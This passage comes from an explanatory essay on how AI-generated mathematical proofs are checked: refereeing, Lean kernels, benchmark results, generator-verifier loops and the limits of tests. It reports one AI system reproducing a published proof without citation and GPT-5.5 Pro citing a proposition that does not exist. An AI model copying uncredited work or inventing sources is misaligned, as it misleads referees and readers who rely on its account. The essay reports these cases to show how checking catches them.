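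The referees also noticed problems that no proof-checking kernel checks for. ProofCouncil's proof about paper Möbius bands followed parts of a recent paper by Richard Schwartz line by line, down to the labels, without citing it. The mathematics was sound enough to pass, but the editors said a journal would probably have immediately rejected such a paper from a human author.

Refereeing also has weaknesses. Experts can miss errors, and the referees debated whether one of ProofCouncil's proofs deserved rejection or major revisions. Each new system also requires a new round of refereeing. But a referee's report usually identifies the faulty step, so other specialists can check the objection. The organizers published the reports along with the proofs.

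### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom required every solution to be a Lean proof, which removed the need for referees. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Fifty of the formal statements came from *Formal Conjectures*. A model drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and could prove either the conjecture or its negation.

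A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, disproving a conjecture about infinite networks and proving one about the prime factors of sums. Four other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more at a total cost of over $220,000. One of these solutions disproved a conjecture that Erdős first made in 1931.

These scores are low, but nobody had to read through flawed answers like Aletheia's 137 to find the successes, because a model that failed had no accepted proof.

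The low scores also understate what the models can do, because a system may find a correct argument and then run out of money turning it into Lean. In an extreme example from Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the argument used a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't contain. A missing formal proof is therefore weak evidence against an argument. Epoch AI also says the formal statements may contain errors and Lean surely has bugs, though it expects these to produce a false acceptance only very rarely.

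### Major results of 2026

Many of the year's best-known AI results in mathematics now have machine-checked proofs. Most of those in the table appear in Liu's (2026) history in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

| Month | Result | Machine check |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | Later proof in Lean |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions | Isabelle, another proof assistant, within a day; later also Lean |
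| August | Ten open problems solved by OpenAI's Astra | Lean proofs of all ten |
| August | Complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Lean |
| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, with an external force | Lean, about 230,000 lines |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Lean, about 17 million lines |
| November | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations without a force | Lean, about 600,000 lines, but the numerical part was not released with it |

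The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear example of evidence that nobody has to take on trust. Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November with only a short explanatory note. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Alpöge had no influence over the wording of the hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a statement vetted by experts. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was identical to that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the result.

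The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check with the help of Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed Lean's kernel and that a second, independently written kernel also found no errors. The AI's help with these checks matters little because the scripts are public and anyone can repeat them. But passing the checks doesn't mean that people understand the proof. Rubinstein's readable account had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it did not prove.

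OpenAI's September result on fluid flow proved a statement that *Formal Conjectures* had published in advance. The statement corresponds to two of the four alternatives in the official description of a million-dollar prize problem, both of which allow an external force. Liu reports disagreement about whether the formal version captures the informal one, which a kernel cannot settle. Liu adds that mathematicians expected the version with a force to be much easier and find it less interesting.

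In October OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. A kernel would catch a sign error that breaks an argument. Liu, who helped to build a model-based proof checker called OSVerify, reports that in 11 of these manuscripts it found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. In another case, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error, and OSVerify then found one. Liu presents these as selected examples, so they don't give an error rate, but they show that a paper can pass many model reviews and still contain an error that a later review finds.

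### Models write and the kernel decides

Model verifiers are still useful. In a hybrid system, models write an argument, criticize it and translate it into Lean. Lean's kernel then checks whether the proof is valid, and a person confirms that the formal statement matches the intended one.

*Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (Le Duc and Liberti, 2025) describes a simple generator-verifier loop. One copy of GPT-5 writes a proof, and another either accepts it or reports where and why it fails. Once the verifier accepts the proof, the prover translates it into Lean. A person then compares the premises and conclusion of the Lean version with the original theorem. Lean checks everything in between, so the person doesn't need to read the proof.

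The guarantee applies only to the formal proof. The informal version may contain a mistake that the translation happened to avoid. Le Duc and Liberti worry more about the opposite case, in which Lean accepts a proof whose premises have changed unnoticed, because people would be slow to doubt a formally certified proof. The human check is meant to address this risk.

Their loop produced proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and for almost a third of 66 open conjectures in number theory. But formalizing them took much longer than expected, and the paper opens by warning readers not to take any of the proofs as correct yet. The researchers used the model verifier's approval to choose which proofs to formalize, but did not treat it as sufficient reason to believe them.

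The kernel also makes repeated sampling more useful. On a hard question, drawing more samples doesn't make an answer accepted by a fallible verifier more likely to be right, but with a false-acceptance rate of zero, every accepted proof is valid. Suppose that 2% of a model's arguments are right and that it manages to formalize half of those. A hundred independent attempts then have a 63% chance of producing an accepted proof, and the 99% of attempts that fail cost only money. If the formal statement is wrong, however, more attempts only make the system more likely to prove the wrong thing.

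### What a passing test shows

Most software has no formal proof, and developers rely on tests, each of which covers a single input.

A program that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year is right about 2000, 2023 and 2024 but wrong about 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The program fails for three years in every 400, so a test on 20 randomly chosen years would miss the fault about 86% of the time. A developer who knows the calendar would test 1900 first. Choosing the right inputs matters more than testing many of them, and a model that leaves the century rule out of a program is unlikely to include 1900 in the tests it writes.

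Many faulty programs get through random tests too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the 27 programs that passed the first 200 tests failed later, as did 21 of 48 in Ron and colleagues' experiment. This is roughly what we should expect, because a program that fails on one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests. Passing all 200 only rules out failure rates above about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Similarly, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's original tests.

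Tests can also reject correct work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which checks each problem's answer with a purpose-built program. Its makers removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs couldn't detect correct solutions reliably enough. Another benchmark, HorizonMath, accepts a proposed formula if it matches a known number to high precision. Its makers say such formulas are "best regarded as conjectures until proven", and they need a language model to reject answers that copy out the number.

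A formal proof that the leap-year program is correct must show that, for every year, it outputs "yes" exactly when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or is divisible by 400. No such proof exists for the faulty program. But if the person writing the specification also forgot about centuries, Lean would accept a proof that the faulty program meets that specification.

With a weak test, at least, anyone can read the list of inputs, notice that it contains no century years and add one.

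### Sources and calculations

Law, history, medicine and business have no proof checker, and most of their questions can't be settled by a test. A model can still separate the parts of its answer that a reader can check from the parts that depend on judgment.

Suppose a model advises a client to appeal a court decision. It quotes a rule that allows 30 days, calculates that a decision of 14 March must be appealed by 13 April, and estimates a 60% chance of winning. The reader can look up the rule and count the days, but has no comparable way to check the 60%, which remains an unverified estimate even if the rest of the advice is right.

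Checking the cited sources catches some serious errors. In the First Proof experiment, GPT-5.5 Pro answered a geometry problem that Larry Guth had set by citing a theorem that was essentially the problem. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. In at least a dozen of the 39 proofs, the referees flagged citations that were wrong or did not support the claim, although the systems built by academic teams had tried to check their citations.

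But finding the source isn't always enough. On another problem, GPT-5.5 Pro cited a real result that holds *almost* everywhere, in a technical sense, as though it held everywhere, and the proof needed the stronger version. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have trouble spotting this error. It helps if the output quotes the exact passage alongside the claim drawn from it, because an expert can then compare the two in minutes.

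Calculations are easier to recheck if the model supplies the data and code along with the result. A reader who reruns a sales forecast can confirm the arithmetic and see how much the conclusion changes if growth is 3% instead of 8%. The rerun can't establish which growth rate is right.
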